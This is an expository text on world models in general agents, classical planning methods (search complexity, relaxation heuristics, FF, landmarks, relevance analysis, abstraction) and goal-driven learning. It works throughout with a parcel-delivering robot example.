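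People often cite Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) for the claim that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller of a certain kind has a deterministic policy. By that standard, a controller that did the same thing in every state would count as a model. The theorems of Richens and colleagues are more informative because they specify what the agent must be able to predict, and for which kinds of goals.

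### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The procedure then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The average errors included these:

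| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped much more when the agent had more experience, which makes sense because the procedure can't recover knowledge the agent doesn't have. With 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. That is enough to estimate a probability of 0.2 to within about 0.03, so most of the remaining error was probably in the agents' own knowledge.

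All the agents failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, so their failure rate, as the theorem defines it, was 1, and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked, and its average error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem would suggest. This is encouraging because real agents are likely to have such gaps too.

However, these agents were model-based. Each built an explicit world model from its experience and used it to plan its actions. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment fairly tests whether the procedure can extract one. But it doesn't show whether agents trained without a model acquire one.

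### Containing a model and planning with one

A robot that looks up its actions in a table does not plan, but it meets the conditions of the theorem if the table gives the right action for every goal up to depth 21 in every situation. An observer could then recover the 0.7 from the point at which the robot's choices change from lamp 2 to lamp 1, even if the number appears nowhere in the table.

The robot's policy contains a world model in the sense that the transition probabilities can be derived from it. This does not mean that the robot consults a model or plans with one. Richens and colleagues claim to have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

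Agents can also use a model only for training. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how a policy can learn from experience simulated by a model, after which the agent can act on the policy alone. Zhu uses "world model" more broadly than Richens and colleagues, to mean any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions.

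The number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, so it seems that an agent of practical size could not store such a table and must calculate most of its answers. But as with Ginsberg's argument about universal plans, this overlooks that a short rule can cover many regular cases. For the goals in the proof, the robot could store the number 0.7 and switch lamp 1 whenever k is at least 0.7 times the number of attempts. This requires some arithmetic but no search through possible futures. Evidence from inside trained networks is needed to tell whether they do more than this.

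Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that this removes a key motivation for model-free training. The theorem better supports their claim about what general agents must know than their claim about how to train them. It rules out an agent that is good at many deep goals but whose policy contains no information about how its world works. The theorem still allows for training a capable agent without giving it a model. If the training succeeds, the agent will have acquired the information along the way, and an engineer may well prefer that to building a model by hand. But if a world is too complicated for an agent to learn its transition probabilities, the agent cannot be reliably good at deep goals there.

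The recovered model describes the real world, which may differ from what the agent believes. A robot that wrongly believed its gripper worked nine times out of ten would switch lamps at k = 9, giving an estimate of 0.9. At k = 8 it would choose an alternative with a 15 per cent chance over one with 85 per cent, so the theorem covers it only if δ is at least 0.82. Richens and colleagues show that one can instead assume the agent does well according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers the agent's beliefs, true or false, but this assumes that the agent has a model instead of proving it.

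Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that even a perfect set of transition probabilities generally does not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a robot has two ways of gripping a parcel, and each works half the time. Both grips might fail on the same occasions, because the parcel is sometimes wet, or each might work exactly when the other would fail. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, but whether the other grip would have held after one slipped depends on which case applies.

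### Irreversible actions and uneven abilities

The requirement that every state be reachable from every other excludes many ordinary situations, since people break things, use them up and lock themselves out. The proof relies on this requirement so that an attempt can be repeated any number of times. In the original parcel world, where every outcome is certain, a single attempt would be enough. One could ask the robot either to switch lamp 1 and then unlock the door, or to switch lamp 2 and then fail to unlock it. A robot with any δ below 1 has to switch lamp 1. But if turning the key might also break the lock for good, one attempt reveals only whether the door is more likely to open than not.

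The assumption that the agent is competent at every goal up to depth n has attracted more criticism. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. They prove that, as goals get deeper without limit, a policy that is not optimal cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed level less than 1. For example, an agent that is 99 per cent as likely as an optimal one to complete a step is only about 37 per cent as likely to complete it 100 times in a row.

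This casts doubt on the remark by Richens and colleagues that, for any δ below 1, the model becomes as accurate as one likes if n is large enough, because imperfect agents may not be able to keep the same δ as n grows. It does not contradict their theorem, which applies to a fixed depth. However, the proof by Lu and colleagues covers only policies that depend solely on the current state and the goal. Such policies are at a disadvantage with ordered sub-goals anyway, because they have no record of which ones they have achieved.

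Lu and colleagues propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. On many websites, success depends on a single step such as logging in, and an agent can succeed even if its model of irrelevant parts of the site is completely wrong. For each transition, they use goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition alone. If the agent does well on these goals, its estimate of the transition's probability must be close to the truth. The part of the error that depends on depth shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than in the original theorem. Another part depends on δ and doesn't shrink with depth, so at p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 the limit on the error never falls below about 0.03. The procedure also needs the true probability as an input, so an examiner can use it to check whether an agent knows what the examiner already knows, but not to learn how an unfamiliar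 world works.

Nayebi requires the agent to do well on average over the either-or goals used in the proof, rather than on every goal. The average error of the recovered model is then small if the average failure rate is low and the goals are deep. This result fits the experiments by Richens and colleagues better than their own theorem does, because their agents failed at some goals and an accurate model could still be recovered from them.

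Nayebi and Cifuentes both extend the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. Cifuentes requires δ to be below 0.5, and the lamp example shows why. A robot that tosses a coin to decide which lamp to switch, and then carries out its attempts properly, has a 50 per cent chance of success for every k. That is always at least half of the best possible chance, so the robot meets the standard for δ = 0.5 even though its choices reveal nothing.

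Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The either-or goal in the original proof includes every possible order of successes and failures, which for ten attempts means 1,024 sequences. Cifuentes instead offers a choice between two sequences, such as three successes in a row or one failure. With a gripper that works 70 per cent of the time, these have chances of about 34 and 30 per cent, so a perfect robot chooses the three successes. If the choice is between four successes in a row and one failure, the chances are about 24 and 30 per cent, so it chooses the failure. These two choices show that the gripper's probability of working is between 0.68 and 0.72. A theorem that requires agents to be good only at such simple goals applies to more agents.

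### When the agent cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know about a world it sees only in part. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds for such agents, even if every state looks the same to them. Even a blind robot must therefore know how its world works, which seems absurd, and Cifuentes discusses why this is so. The goals in the proof refer to the true states, so the robot can reach a goal without noticing. It also has unlimited time, so by moving at random it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as often as the goal requires. The only decision that matters is which lamp to switch at the start, and for that the robot needs to know the probability.

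The result may therefore fail if the robot has to reach its goals quickly. It also fails if the goals refer only to what the robot can observe. For example, a robot that receives the same signal in every state can be optimal for all goals about its signals without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes's theorem is correct, but it depends heavily on a definition of goals that few designers would choose for an agent with limited senses.

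Nayebi's results for partly visible worlds concern what the agent can observe. Several hidden states may fit the same observation, and different hidden mechanisms may produce the same observations, so an agent's success does not in general reveal how the hidden part of the world works. Nayebi proves that a successful agent must remember whatever affects its predictions. Suppose the robot cannot see whether the door is locked. Once it has unlocked the door, its memory must change, because an attempt to walk into C would now turn out differently. But it need not know whether the lock is mechanical or electronic if both would look the same in every test. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

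*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that can see the current state but does not know which of several environments it is in. For example, two buildings might look alike from room B, except that the key turns left in one and right in the other, and a wrong turn jams the lock. A sign in room A identifies the building. When the robot reaches the door, it can no longer see which way to turn the key, so a robot that succeeds in both buildings must have remembered something from the sign. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent close enough to optimal in all its environments must have different memories wherever two of them require different actions in the same state. A perfect agent would never have the same memory at the door in both buildings.

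A robot that remembers only the word "left" could open the door, but its memory would be far from a world model, because it could not predict how often the key would stick. To recover the transition probabilities, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the agent's memory holds enough information to predict how well each action would serve a range of additional goals that test what happens one step later.

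## How does a classical planner find a plan and tell which facts matter?

An agent with a correct model of its world still has to use it to find a plan. The most obvious method is to try everything. Breadth-first search checks every state one action away from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on until it finds one that satisfies the goal. In the parcel world without lamps, the goal first holds eight actions from the start, and the search goes through 26 states before it reaches that depth. With the ten lamps, it goes through 5,119, and the extra states differ from the original 26 only in which lamps are on.

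A computer can still do this in a moment, but the number of states can double with every added fact. Geffner calculates that 30 facts allow about a billion states and 100 facts more than 10^30. At ten million states a second, a computer would need about 4 × 10^15 years to go through all the states that 100 facts allow. A useful planner therefore has to find a plan while looking at a tiny fraction of the states, and its only guidance is the description of the problem.

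### The worst case

Plans can also be extremely long. Suppose the robot could switch lamp 1 at any time, but could switch each other lamp only while the lamp before it was on and any lamps before that one were off. It would need 512 actions to turn on lamp 10. Each further lamp doubles the number of actions, so lamp 30 would take over 500 million.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and computer scientists generally assume that no fast method exists for them, although nobody has proved it.

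A computer can work out whether a plan exists using a moderate amount of memory, even when the plan itself could be too long to store. To find out whether the robot can get from one state to another in a billion actions, the computer goes through every possible halfway state and checks whether half a billion actions would be enough for each half. It splits those checks in the same way until only single actions are left. It has to remember only about thirty halfway states at any time, though it may take an extremely long time to finish.

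For the other half of the proof, Bylander showed how to write each step of a computer with limited memory as an action. A planner that was fast on every STRIPS problem could therefore be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. This holds even when each action has at most two preconditions, both requiring a fact to be true, and at most two effects.

Bylander found these results discouraging for general-purpose planning. Geffner is less worried, because the results only rule out a planner that is fast on every problem from every domain. Planning competitions use a more modest test of how many problems a planner can solve in domains its developers have never seen. This seems the better standard, because the worst cases are mostly problems built to be hard, and everyday problems have regularities that a planner can exploit.

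### Working back from the goal

The first AI planner, according to Geffner, was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s. It used *means-ends analysis*, which compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an action that reduces it. If that action isn't possible yet, its missing preconditions become new goals. The original STRIPS program also worked this way.

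In the parcel world, the difference is that the parcel is not in A. The only action that changes this is putting the parcel down in A. The robot is already in A, but it isn't holding the parcel, so it must pick the parcel up in C. To get into C, it must be in B with the door unlocked. To unlock the door, it needs the key, which it can pick up immediately. The planner has now found most of the plan without considering any of the lamps.

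When the planner first checked the conditions for putting the parcel down, the robot was in A, as required. But the robot is in C once it has the parcel, so the planner must detect that this condition no longer holds and add the two moves back to A.

Sometimes a planner can't repair the damage without wasted work, however much it checks. Gerald Sussman described the standard example, now known as the Sussman anomaly, in his doctoral research in the early 1970s. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands next to them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The robot can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

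- If the planner begins with "A on B", the robot puts C on the table and A on B. It then can't put B on C without taking A off again.
- If the planner begins with "B on C", the robot puts B on C straight away. A is now at the bottom of the whole pile, and the robot has to take the pile apart.

The shortest plan is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. The first move works towards one sub-goal, the second achieves the other, and the third completes the first sub-goal. A planner that completes one sub-goal before working on the next can't find this plan, whichever sub-goal it starts with. The robot that had to leave the parcel in A and the key in C was a milder case, since treating its two goals separately added only two actions.

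Partial-order planners deal with the problem by leaving the order of actions open until they find a conflict. The robot can move B onto C only while nothing is on top of B, so the planner adds the constraint that B must go onto C before A goes onto B. UCPOP, the leading planner by the early 1990s, worked this way. Geffner says that such planners always find a plan if there is one, but that they cope poorly with large problems because they face too many choices with too little guidance. Bylander had noticed a similar limitation in means-ends analysis. Of the restricted types of problem that he proved to be solvable quickly, it seemed to solve easily only the one in which actions have no preconditions.

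### Pretending that nothing becomes false

Most later planners search forwards from the initial state, but with an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. Geffner compares blind search to planning a drive from Los Angeles to New York by first finding the best route to every closer city, including Mexico City. People looking at a map favour roads that lead northeast. A heuristic gives a program a similar sense of direction. The search algorithm A\*, for example, always continues from the state with the lowest value of

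f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the number of actions taken so far and h(s) is the estimated number still to come. If the estimate is never too high, it is *admissible*, and A\* is sure to find a shortest plan.

A planner can get an estimate by solving an easier version of the problem. For example, the straight-line distance to New York is how far one would drive if straight roads joined all cities. Straight-line distance works only for maps, but a general planner has to simplify any problem using only the action models.

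The most common simplification is the *delete relaxation*, in which the planner ignores everything that actions make false. In the relaxed parcel world, the robot moves to B and is still in A. It picks up the parcel in C, and the parcel is both in its hand and on the floor. This is physically impossible, but Bylander's results explain why it helps. If actions only add facts, and preconditions only require facts to be true, no action can block a later one or undo part of the goal. The planner can keep applying every available action until the goal is true. Three of the twelve facts are true at the start, so it never needs more than nine actions.

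Finding the *shortest* relaxed plan is still NP-hard, because one action may serve several purposes and it is difficult to choose the smallest set that covers them all. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, therefore estimate the cost of one fact at a time. A fact that is already true costs nothing. For any other fact p,

g(p) = the minimum, over all actions a that add p, of 1 + g(preconditions of a)

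This leaves open how to combine the costs of several preconditions. Taking the highest cost gives the estimate h-max, while adding the costs gives h-add. The results in the parcel world are as follows.

| Fact | Action that adds it | Cost using the maximum | Cost using the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| holding(key) | Pick up the key in A | 1 | 1 |
| robot-at(B) | Move from A to B | 1 | 1 |
| unlocked | Unlock the door | 1 + max(1, 1) = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
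| robot-at(C) | Move from B to C | 1 + max(1, 2) = 3 | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 |
| holding(parcel) | Pick up the parcel in C | 1 + max(3, 0) = 4 | 1 + 5 + 0 = 6 |
| at(parcel, A) | Put down the parcel in A | 1 + max(0, 4) = 5 | 1 + 0 + 6 = 7 |

So h-max is 5 and h-add is 7. The shortest relaxed plan has six actions, one for each row of the table. The maximum is lower because getting the key and moving to B both take one action, and it counts only one of them. The sum is higher because the robot must be in B both to unlock the door and to go through it, so the trip to B is counted twice. All three are below the true distance of 8 because the relaxed robot still counts as being in A after it moves to B, so it doesn't have to walk back.

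The differences are much larger with more than one parcel. Suppose ten parcels lie in C, the customer wants all of them in A, and the robot can carry them together. The real task takes 26 actions and the shortest relaxed plan has 24. But h-max is still 5, since it uses only the highest estimate for any one parcel, while h-add is 70, since it counts a separate trip for each parcel. Unlike h-max, h-add is not admissible, but it is often more useful because it counts every goal.

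Bonet and Geffner entered HSP, a planner that used h-add, in the 1998 planning competition. It searched by *hill-climbing*, moving at each step to the neighbouring state with the lowest estimate. In the first round it solved 82 of 140 problems, while its three rivals solved 63 or 64 each, although it often took longer. In the second round it solved nine of 15 problems, and the best rival solved eleven. Hill-climbing can miss plans that exist, so they then built a version that keeps track of all the states it has found and continues from the one with the lowest value of g(s) + 5h(s). The factor of five makes the search head more directly for the goal, but the plans it finds are usually longer. Bonet and Geffner report that this simpler planner did better than HSP.

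### How FF searches

In *The FF Planning System*, Hoffmann and Nebel (2001) use the length of an actual relaxed plan as their estimate. FF builds the relaxed world in layers until the goal appears, then works back to collect the actions it needs. Its relaxed plan isn't always the shortest, but FF counts an action only once even when it serves several purposes. The layers come from Graphplan, an influential planner of the mid-1990s, which also recorded which facts and actions exclude each other.

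The table follows the estimate along the shortest plan for the parcel, taking the shortest relaxed plan each time.

| Action just taken | Relaxed plan from here | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8 |
| Pick up the key | 5 | 7 |
| Move to B | 5 | 6 |
| Unlock the door | 4 | 5 |
| Move to C | 4 | 4 |
| Pick up the parcel | 3 | 3 |
| Move to B | 2 | 2 |
| Move to A | 1 | 1 |
| Put down the parcel | 0 | 0 |

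Twice, the robot makes progress but the estimate stays the same. For instance, when the robot leaves A, it gets closer to the door, but the relaxed plan must now include a move back to A. At such points, the estimate gives ordinary hill-climbing no guidance. FF uses *enforced hill-climbing*, which does a breadth-first search from the current state until it finds a state with a strictly lower estimate, then follows the whole path to it. When the robot is at A with the key, the search looks two actions ahead and finds that unlocking the door lowers the estimate to 4.

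FF also uses the relaxed plan to decide which actions to consider. The actions in that plan that the robot can perform immediately are called *helpful actions*. At the start there are two, picking up the key and moving to B, so FF ignores the ten lamp switches. With these two techniques, FF evaluates at most eleven different states on its way to the goal, while breadth-first search goes through 5,119 before reaching it.

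FF's estimates also guide it through the Sussman anomaly without a mistake. At the start, the shortest relaxed plan has three actions. Putting B on C first leaves the estimate at 3, because the robot would have to remove B and C before it could move A. Only putting C on the table reduces the estimate to 2. From there, putting A on B would leave it at 2, while putting B on C reduces it to 1. The relaxation ignores what actions destroy, but FF recalculates its estimate in every state, so it accounts for the destroyed facts one step later.

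The relaxed estimate can lead the search to commit to a state from which the goal is out of reach. Suppose the robot's battery lasts for exactly four moves. In the relaxed world the battery never runs down, so the estimate is no higher with charge for one more move than with charge for ten. Considering only the helpful actions can also exclude an action that the plan needs. If enforced hill-climbing fails for either reason, FF starts again with a slower search that considers every action, as Hoffmann explains in *The Metric-FF Planning System*, which extends the method to numerical quantities. The system Helmert (2006) described in *The Fast Downward Planning System* can instead prefer helpful actions without discarding the others.

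### Finding out that the lamps don't matter

FF ignores the lamps in each state because they aren't in the relaxed plan. *Relevance analysis* can remove them before the search begins. Nebel, Dimopoulos and Koehler (1997) point out in *Ignoring Irrelevant Facts and Operators in Plan Generation* that we should expect irrelevant information whenever one description of the world has to serve many goals. If a robot transports things, guides visitors and cleans rooms, most of what it can do is irrelevant to any single request.

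The simplest analysis works back from the goal. It starts with the facts in the goal, keeps every action that adds one of them, adds the preconditions of those actions to its list of facts, and repeats this until the list stops growing. For the parcel it goes like this:

1. The goal is at(parcel, A). Putting the parcel down in A adds it, so the analysis keeps that action and its preconditions, robot-at(A) and holding(parcel).
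2. The robot can pick up the parcel in any room where it lies, so all three pick-up actions stay, and with them all three positions of the robot and the parcel. The actions that put the parcel down in B and C now stay too.
3. The robot gets from room to room by moving. Moving into C requires unlocked, so the analysis keeps the unlock action, which requires holding(key).
4. The six actions for picking up and putting down the key stay for the same reason as those for the parcel.

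The list now contains all twelve facts and all 17 actions of the original problem. None of these actions has a precondition about lamps, so the analysis never reaches the ten lamp facts or the 20 actions that switch lamps. A planner can delete them before it searches.

This method is fast and never removes anything that a plan needs, but it keeps many actions that no sensible plan would use, such as putting the key down in C. The shortest plan uses only eight of the 17 actions. The lamps are also an unusually easy case. Nebel and colleagues found that working back like this saved almost nothing on the problems they tried. If the customer also asks for all the lamps to be off, as they already are, the goal includes the lamps and the analysis keeps all 20 of their actions, although the robot should never touch them. Nebel and colleagues tested a similar case with a paint action and a goal that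 the blocks still be white at the end. Graphplan slowed down with every colour they added, while UCPOP, which works backwards, was hardly affected. But Graphplan was so much faster on taller stacks that it still outperformed UCPOP.

No method for deciding which facts matter can be both fast and exact. Suppose someone adds a magic button to a planning problem, and pressing it achieves the goal. The robot can do without the button if and only if the original problem has a plan. A program that could always tell which actions are dispensable could therefore also tell whether a problem has a plan, and Bylander proved that deciding this is PSPACE-complete. Nebel and colleagues show that deciding relevance exactly is also PSPACE-complete.

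They therefore gave up the guarantee. Their stronger filters work back from the goal while ignoring conflicts between actions, look for the smallest set of initial facts from which the goal could follow, and discard whatever does not depend on that set. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so the program keeps only the ten best candidates at each point. On one large block-stacking problem, this cut Graphplan's time from 319 seconds to 26. In a grid of streets modelled on Manhattan, Graphplan alone ran out of memory after 24 hours, but after 14 seconds of filtering it found a plan in another 12 seconds.

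The filters sometimes removed too much. In a rocket transport problem, one version discarded a rocket that the plan needed, so Graphplan found no solution. In a travelling-salesman problem, each road was represented as two one-way roads, and the filters often kept only one direction. Similarly, a filter that kept only the six actions in the parcel robot's relaxed plan would let the robot get to C and pick up the parcel but leave it no action for coming back. Nebel and colleagues recommend trying the strictest filter first, because Graphplan fails quickly when something essential is missing, and using the full problem if every filter fails.

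### Facts that no plan can avoid

Relevance analysis finds what might contribute to the goal. A planner can also look for what *must* happen. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, define a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan. Facts in the initial state and the goal qualify trivially. Between them, the parcel problem has five:

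- the robot holds the key;
- the robot is in B;
- the door is unlocked;
- the robot is in C;
- the robot holds the parcel.

The first two can come in either order, since the robot could go to B and return for the key. Both must come before the door is unlocked, and the remaining three must follow in the order given. In the first section's terms, landmarks are tactical goals that the agent cannot skip. A planner can derive them from the action models, so nobody has to supply them.

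To find candidates, the planner again works backwards from the goal, but this time it keeps only what all the alternatives have in common. The parcel can get to A only if the robot puts it down there, so the robot must first hold it. There are three actions for picking up the parcel, one for each room, but the parcel starts in C and stays there until the robot picks it up. The first pickup must therefore happen in C, so the robot must be in C. The robot can enter C only from B, through a door that must be unlocked, and it needs the key to unlock it.

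To test whether "unlocked" is a landmark, the planner removes every action that adds it, then applies the remaining actions under the delete relaxation until no new facts appear. The relaxed robot gets to be in both A and B, holds the key and puts it down in both rooms, but it can't reach the goal. The real robot can't reach the goal without "unlocked" either, because the relaxed robot can reach everything the real one can. Every fact that passes this test is therefore a genuine landmark.

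The test can miss landmarks that exist only because actions make facts false. If the robot could hold only one object at a time, it would have to put the key down before it could pick up the parcel. The test would miss this because, in the relaxed problem, the robot's hand still counts as empty after it picks up the key. An exact test would again be as hard as planning, because in the problem with the magic button, "the button has been pressed" is a landmark if and only if the original problem has no plan.

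Hoffmann and colleagues also look for orders that are reasonable but not necessary. In the Sussman anomaly, both "A on B" and "B on C" are goals. The robot could achieve "A on B" first, but it would have to undo that later, so it is reasonable to achieve "B on C" first. Earlier researchers had defined such orders for the user's stated goals, and Hoffmann and colleagues extended them to landmarks. They then used the ordered landmarks to break a task into smaller ones, which they gave one after another to an existing planner such as FF.

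A planner can instead estimate the distance to the goal by counting the landmarks still to come. In the parcel problem, the count starts at six, including the goal, and drops by one for each landmark the robot achieves. But once the robot has picked up the parcel in C, the count is one, while the true distance is three. The robot started in A, so a simple count leaves out the need to return there. A more careful count includes facts that are no longer true but will be needed again.

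LAMA combines this type of estimate with FF's. Richter and Westphal (2010) built it on top of Fast Downward, and it won the 2008 planning competition's track for planners that don't have to find the shortest plan. The combination makes sense because a relaxed plan gives a detailed but sometimes misleading picture of the remaining actions, while landmarks are the main stages that every plan must pass through.

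### Looking at the problem with less detail

A *causal graph* also shows which parts of a problem depend on which others. It has one point for each variable: the robot's position, the key's, the parcel's, the door and each lamp. An arrow runs from one variable to another if some action that changes the second also depends on or changes the first. Arrows run from the robot to the key, the parcel and the door, and from the key to the door. Another runs from the door back to the robot, because the robot can enter C only if the door is unlocked. No arrows connect the lamps to anything, so a planner that follows the arrows backwards from the parcel leaves them out, as the relevance analysis did, but it can discard only whole variables.

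Because of the loop between the robot and the door, the planner can't settle one completely before it considers the other. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general even for problems without such loops, where a planner could go through the variables in order. Fast Downward originally based its estimates on the causal graph, and Richter and Westphal replaced these estimates in LAMA with a variant of FF's.

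Planning with an *abstraction* means leaving out details at first and adding them later. ABSTRIPS, which Earl Sacerdoti described in 1974, ranked preconditions by importance. It first found a plan that satisfied only the most important ones and then filled in the rest level by level. If it treated the lock as a detail, it would begin with a plan of six actions: two moves to C, picking up the parcel, two moves back and putting it down. It would then insert the two actions for taking the key and unlocking the door. This saves a lot of work if the details can always be filled in. If the key were missing, ABSTRIPS would make the six-action plan first and only then fail to complete it.

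Craig Knoblock later developed a program that automatically found levels where filling in details can never disturb what the planner has already decided. In the parcel world, the parcel's position could form the top level, with a plan of two actions: picking it up in C and putting it down in A. The robot's position, the key and the door would share the level below, partly because of the loop in the causal graph. The robot can walk about and unlock doors without moving a parcel on the floor or letting go of one it holds.

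Chen and colleagues describe how planners also get heuristics from abstractions, by solving a version of the problem that keeps only some of its features. If the planner tracks the robot and the parcel but ignores the key and the door, the distance is 6. The shortest relaxed plan also has six actions, but it includes the key and leaves out the walk back, which the abstraction counts. Using several heuristics together can therefore help, because they may miss different actions.

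### What happens if an action model is wrong

All these methods draw their conclusions from the action models. A small mistake in one model can therefore mislead them all in the same way. Suppose the person who wrote the model for unlocking forgot to say that the robot must hold the key:

- Relevance analysis no longer has any reason to keep the key. It drops the six actions for handling it and leaves eleven.
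- "The robot holds the key" disappears from the landmarks.
- The shortest relaxed plan shrinks from six actions to five.
- The planner returns a plan with seven actions, in which the robot goes straight to the door and fails to open it.

The results agree perfectly, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake. Planning again doesn't help either. As long as the model stays the same, the robot at the door gets the same advice and keeps trying to unlock it without the key.

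If the model left out that unlocking makes the door unlocked, the planner would wrongly conclude that no plan exists. An unnecessary condition usually does less harm. If the model required lamp 3 to be on before the robot could unlock the door, relevance analysis would keep that lamp, and the plan would have nine actions instead of eight but would still deliver the parcel. An unnecessary condition does serious harm only when the robot can't satisfy it, for example if lamp 3 has burnt out.

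As Chen and colleagues point out, engineers have traditionally written these models by hand, so the engineers recognised the structure that planners exploit. An agent that has to learn how its world works starts without that help. Until it learns that the key opens the door, it can work back from the parcel only as far as the locked door.

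## How can a goal narrow what an agent attends to and learns?

Suppose the parcel robot has no action models and must find out what its actions do by trying them. Most of its actions switch lamps, so if it acts at random, it will mostly learn true things about lamps that don't help with the parcel.

### Deciding what is worth learning

A learner doesn't have time to learn everything it could. Ram and Leake (1994), in *A Framework for Goal-Driven Learning*, conclude that a learner should work out what information its goals require and concentrate on that. Knowledge can be true without being useful, and its usefulness depends on the task. They cite work by desJardins (1992) on using estimates of usefulness to choose what to learn, and psychological studies in which people with different goals processed information differently.

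Ram and Leake give the example of someone in New York who has $500, knows nothing about stereos and wants to buy a good one. The buyer needs to find out which shops are good and how to judge the equipment. They call these needs *learning goals* because they describe what the buyer should come to know, whereas the *task goal* of buying a stereo describes a change in the world. The buyer can choose how to learn, for example by reading magazines, asking friends or taking a stereo apart. A learning goal also includes the reason for wanting the knowledge, so the buyer can put the goal aside and return to it if they meet an expert at a party.

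*Planning to Learn* makes the broader claim that acquiring knowledge is intentional action. It argues that learning from experience requires decisions about what is worth learning, even when the process is automatic. This is hard to dispute if any kind of selection counts as a decision, but that definition would also cover a camera that records only in black and white. Ram and Leake avoid this problem by counting something as a goal only if the learner represents it explicitly and can plan to achieve it.

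A learner with limited time must be selective, but the current goal may not be the best basis for selecting. A robot that has ignored the lamps has to start learning again if the next customer wants lamp 7 on. An agent could instead follow a general rule, such as attending only to things that have just changed. Foner and his thesis supervisor, Pattie Maes, tested such rules, and Foner then added goals, which makes it possible to compare how much each contributes. Selecting by rule and selecting by goal are both forms of *focus of attention*, which means restricting the inputs, actions or stored knowledge that a learner processes at a given time.

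### Learning from every change

Foner started with a program that Gary Drescher (1991) wrote to model how infants learn. The simulated infant lives in a grid of seven by seven squares that contains a few objects. It has a hand, a body that stays in one place, and an eye that sees five by five squares, with more detail in the centre. It can take ten actions: moving its eye or its hand one square in any of four directions, and opening or closing its hand. Its senses consist of bits that are on or off, such as whether a particular square of its view contains an object, and the program has no built-in information about which bits belong together.

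The program stores what it learns as *schemas*, each consisting of a context, an action and a result. For example, if the eye is at (2,3) and the infant moves it right, the eye will be at (3,3). A schema resembles an action model, with the context as the precondition and the result as the effect, but it may cover only one of an action's effects. Each schema also has a record of how often its prediction has been right, and counts as reliable if that is often enough.

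Here is how the program could learn about the locked door in the parcel world, if the robot can attempt any action anywhere:

1. It begins with a bare schema for each action, which has no context and no result.
2. For each action and each bit, it compares how often the bit turns on with the action and without it. The door becomes unlocked only when the robot tries to unlock it, so the program creates a schema with unlocking as the action and "unlocked" as the result.
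3. This schema often fails. For every bit, the program compares how often the schema succeeds when the bit is on and when it is off. It succeeds more often when the robot is holding the key, so the program creates a more specific schema with "holding the key" as its context.
4. The new schema still fails outside B, so another comparison of the same kind adds "the robot is in B" to the context.

This method can find causes that nobody thought to look for, but it has to make the same comparisons for every lamp. At each step, the program goes through every bit for every schema twice, once to update its statistics and once to look for new schemas:

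comparisons per step = 2 × number of bits × number of schemas

With ten lamps, the parcel world has 22 bits and 37 bare schemas, so the program makes 1,628 comparisons per step. Once the robot has 1,000 schemas, the program makes 44,000 comparisons per step, so it slows down as it learns. Foner's infant had over 7,000 schemas after runs of ten or twenty thousand steps.

### Ignoring whatever has not changed

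Animals consider only some of the possible connections between events. A rat that becomes sick treats whatever it ate recently as the cause, and has great difficulty learning to connect the sickness with a light or a bell. Evolution has given it a bias that suits this particular problem. Foner and Maes wanted a rule that would work in almost any world, so they relied on the fact that most effects follow their causes quickly.

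The best-performing version of the program updates its statistics only for bits that have changed in the last two steps, and only for the bare schemas and schemas that mention a changed bit. When it looks for new schemas, it considers only bits that changed in the last step and schemas whose statistics it has just updated. In the parcel world, it would ignore a lamp except just after someone had switched it.

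The rule misses delayed effects. Foner tried looking back as far as 100 steps, but this hardly improved learning in the infant's world, where effects are immediate. The rule would save nothing in a world where every bit changed at every step and every schema mentioned every bit.

### Lists of percepts and actions

The rule still lets the robot learn about lamps whenever it switches one. In *Goal-dependent Learning*, Foner therefore gives each tactical goal a list of *percepts*, the bits that the program may attend to, and a list of permitted actions. The program switches between goals using a *finite-state machine*, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state under set conditions. If the agent has not achieved the current goal, the machine either keeps that goal or switches to a fallback that the programmer chose.

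In the main task of identifying an object, the infant at first attends only to the position of its eye and to the coarse image, and it can move only its eye. Once the object is in the central region, the infant also attends to fine detail. After identifying the object, it acts at random for a while, because otherwise it would start the next attempt with the object already in the right place. None of the goals involves the hand, so the program learns almost nothing about grasping or touch.

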